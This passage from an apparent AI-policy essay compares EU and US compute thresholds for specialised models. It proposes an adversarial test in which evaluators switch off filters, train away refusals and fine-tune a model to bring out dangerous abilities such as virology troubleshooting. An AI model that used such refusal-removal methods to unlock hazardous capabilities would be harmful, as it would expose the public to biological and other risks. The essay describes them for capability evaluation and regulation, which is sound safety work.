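In the middle case, the total is high enough to presume systemic risk, but the medical company doesn't meet the usual test for becoming a provider, and the base developer never trained a model above 10²⁵. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines say who is responsible for a modification below one third. By implication, the original developer is responsible unless the company modifying the model sells it under its own name. A medical company usually would, so the duties might fall on it anyway.

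Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't settle whether several small modifications count together. It advises companies to keep a running total and suggests that base developers use contracts to require information from anyone who modifies their models. Developers of open-source models have less freedom to do this, because they can lose their exemptions if their terms are restrictive.

### How US rules would treat the same model

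California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The medical model used about a ninth of that, so the law would not cover it. The heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A much larger specialist model might still fall outside SB 53, because the law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A developer could argue that it had designed its model only for medicine. That argument would help less under the EU's test, which is based on the tasks the model can competently perform.

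The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme. Its definition of these systems also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but doesn't require them to be general-purpose. The bill would not cover the medical model in the example, but it would cover a specialised model in any field above the threshold.

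### Harmless specialists and convenient labels

Critics of compute rules can fairly say that the rules burden harmless specialised models. If JetBrains had trained the first Mellum on 5 trillion tokens of code instead of 4 trillion, it would have used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and crossed the EU's lower threshold. The model might have completed code a little better, but it would have contained no more information about pathogens.

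Compute rules can also miss dangerous specialists. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences rather than language, so the EU's presumption probably doesn't cover it, however much compute was used to train it. Distillation creates another gap. A developer that trains a small specialist to imitate a large model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large model, although it must count the compute it used to generate private training data.

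The burden is mostly documentation at 10²³ FLOP but includes serious safety work at 10²⁵. The European Commission cites a 2024 estimate that training a model at the higher threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a company that can pay for that can also afford to test its claim of narrow risk. The burden may be heavier for a smaller company that pays only for the last part of the training.

The opposing worry is that exemptions based on labels would encourage developers to relabel general models. A developer could give a general model some medical training, call it a medical model and keep nearly all its other abilities. OpenAI sells its Codex models for programming but treats them as High risk in biology, so a model's label can be a poor guide to its risks. The EU rule that one company's versions count as one model prevents the simplest form of relabelling, but a company could still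 describe a general model as medical from the start.

The stronger argument is against exempting models just because they are labelled as specialised, since specialised models usually keep their general abilities. But a developer that has built a narrow model should still have a way to prove it.

### A test that could settle a case

The developer's claim is that its model lacks certain dangerous abilities and that nobody could restore them cheaply. A convincing test would have to try to prove this wrong:

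1. Before testing starts, the developer lists the dangerous abilities that its model is supposed to lack, and the developer and regulator agree on results that would disprove the claim.
2. Independent testers receive the weights, or equivalent access for fine-tuning. They switch off any filters and train away the model's refusals.
3. They give the specialist dangerous-capability tests from outside its field, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. They also test the base model and a comparison model that never learned the subject.
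4. They try to raise the specialist's scores without training it. They phrase requests in the style of its own field, allow many attempts, provide tools and put relevant documents in the prompt.
5. They fine-tune the specialist and the comparison model on the same examples, starting with a few hundred and increasing the number. They test both on topics that the examples did not cover, and repeat the training with different settings.
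6. They report the best result at each stage, together with the compute, the number and source of the examples, and the hours of expert work.

Testers can check their methods on the base model. If they know it can help with virology but can't get it to do so, their methods are too weak to show that the specialist's risks are narrow. If the specialist was trained from scratch and has no base model, they can use a capable general model of similar size instead.

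If the specialist learns virology much faster than the comparison model, it probably kept some of the knowledge or has a general skill for learning new subjects. Either gives reason to doubt that it will stay narrow. The specialist should also remain below a fixed level of danger after fine-tuning, because both models could learn a subject with little compute.

Testing at this level would take little compute compared with training. Fine-tuning with 10²¹ FLOP would use about 0.01% of the training compute for the medical model in the worked example. One H100 chip would need about 900 hours at the speed JetBrains achieved with Mellum. That much compute could train a 100-billion-parameter model on roughly 1.7 billion tokens. Expert time and good examples would probably be harder to obtain than the chips.

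The EU procedure already allows such evidence, since developers may submit anything that bears on a model's capabilities. But the guidelines' advice on contesting a classification doesn't specify how hard a developer must try to elicit those capabilities, so two companies could submit the same low score after very different amounts of effort. The Commission also expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. Its AI Office has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

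### What a pass would show

Passing the test would show that capable testers could not get the listed abilities out of the model with a stated amount of time, data and compute. That is much stronger evidence than a low benchmark score or a high refusal rate, and it would justify treating the model differently from its base model for the harms tested.

It would not prove that the abilities were absent. If a model fails all of n independent tasks, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

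1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that fails all 100 test attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 3%. At that rate, someone who made 23 independent attempts and could recognise a correct answer would have about an even chance of getting one. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble what an attacker would want.

An attacker might use more compute than the testers did, or have better examples. If the testers stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, their result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with 10²³ FLOP. This gap may be acceptable for a closed model while its weights are secure, but a developer that plans to release the weights should allow for attackers who are better equipped than the testers.

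A pass also would not show that the model's skill in its own field is safe, or that the model behaves well. The EU rules handle such a limited result awkwardly because they class a model as either having systemic risk or not. A regulator could still use the result to decide how much biology testing a coding model needs, while keeping every cybersecurity duty in place.

The result would also go out of date, because a new elicitation method could reveal an ability that the testers missed, and further training could add one. The EU's requirement to notify the Commission again after a substantial change should cover new training by the same developer. It is less clear whether it covers an outsider's discovery of a better way to elicit abilities the model already has, so an exemption should have an expiry date.
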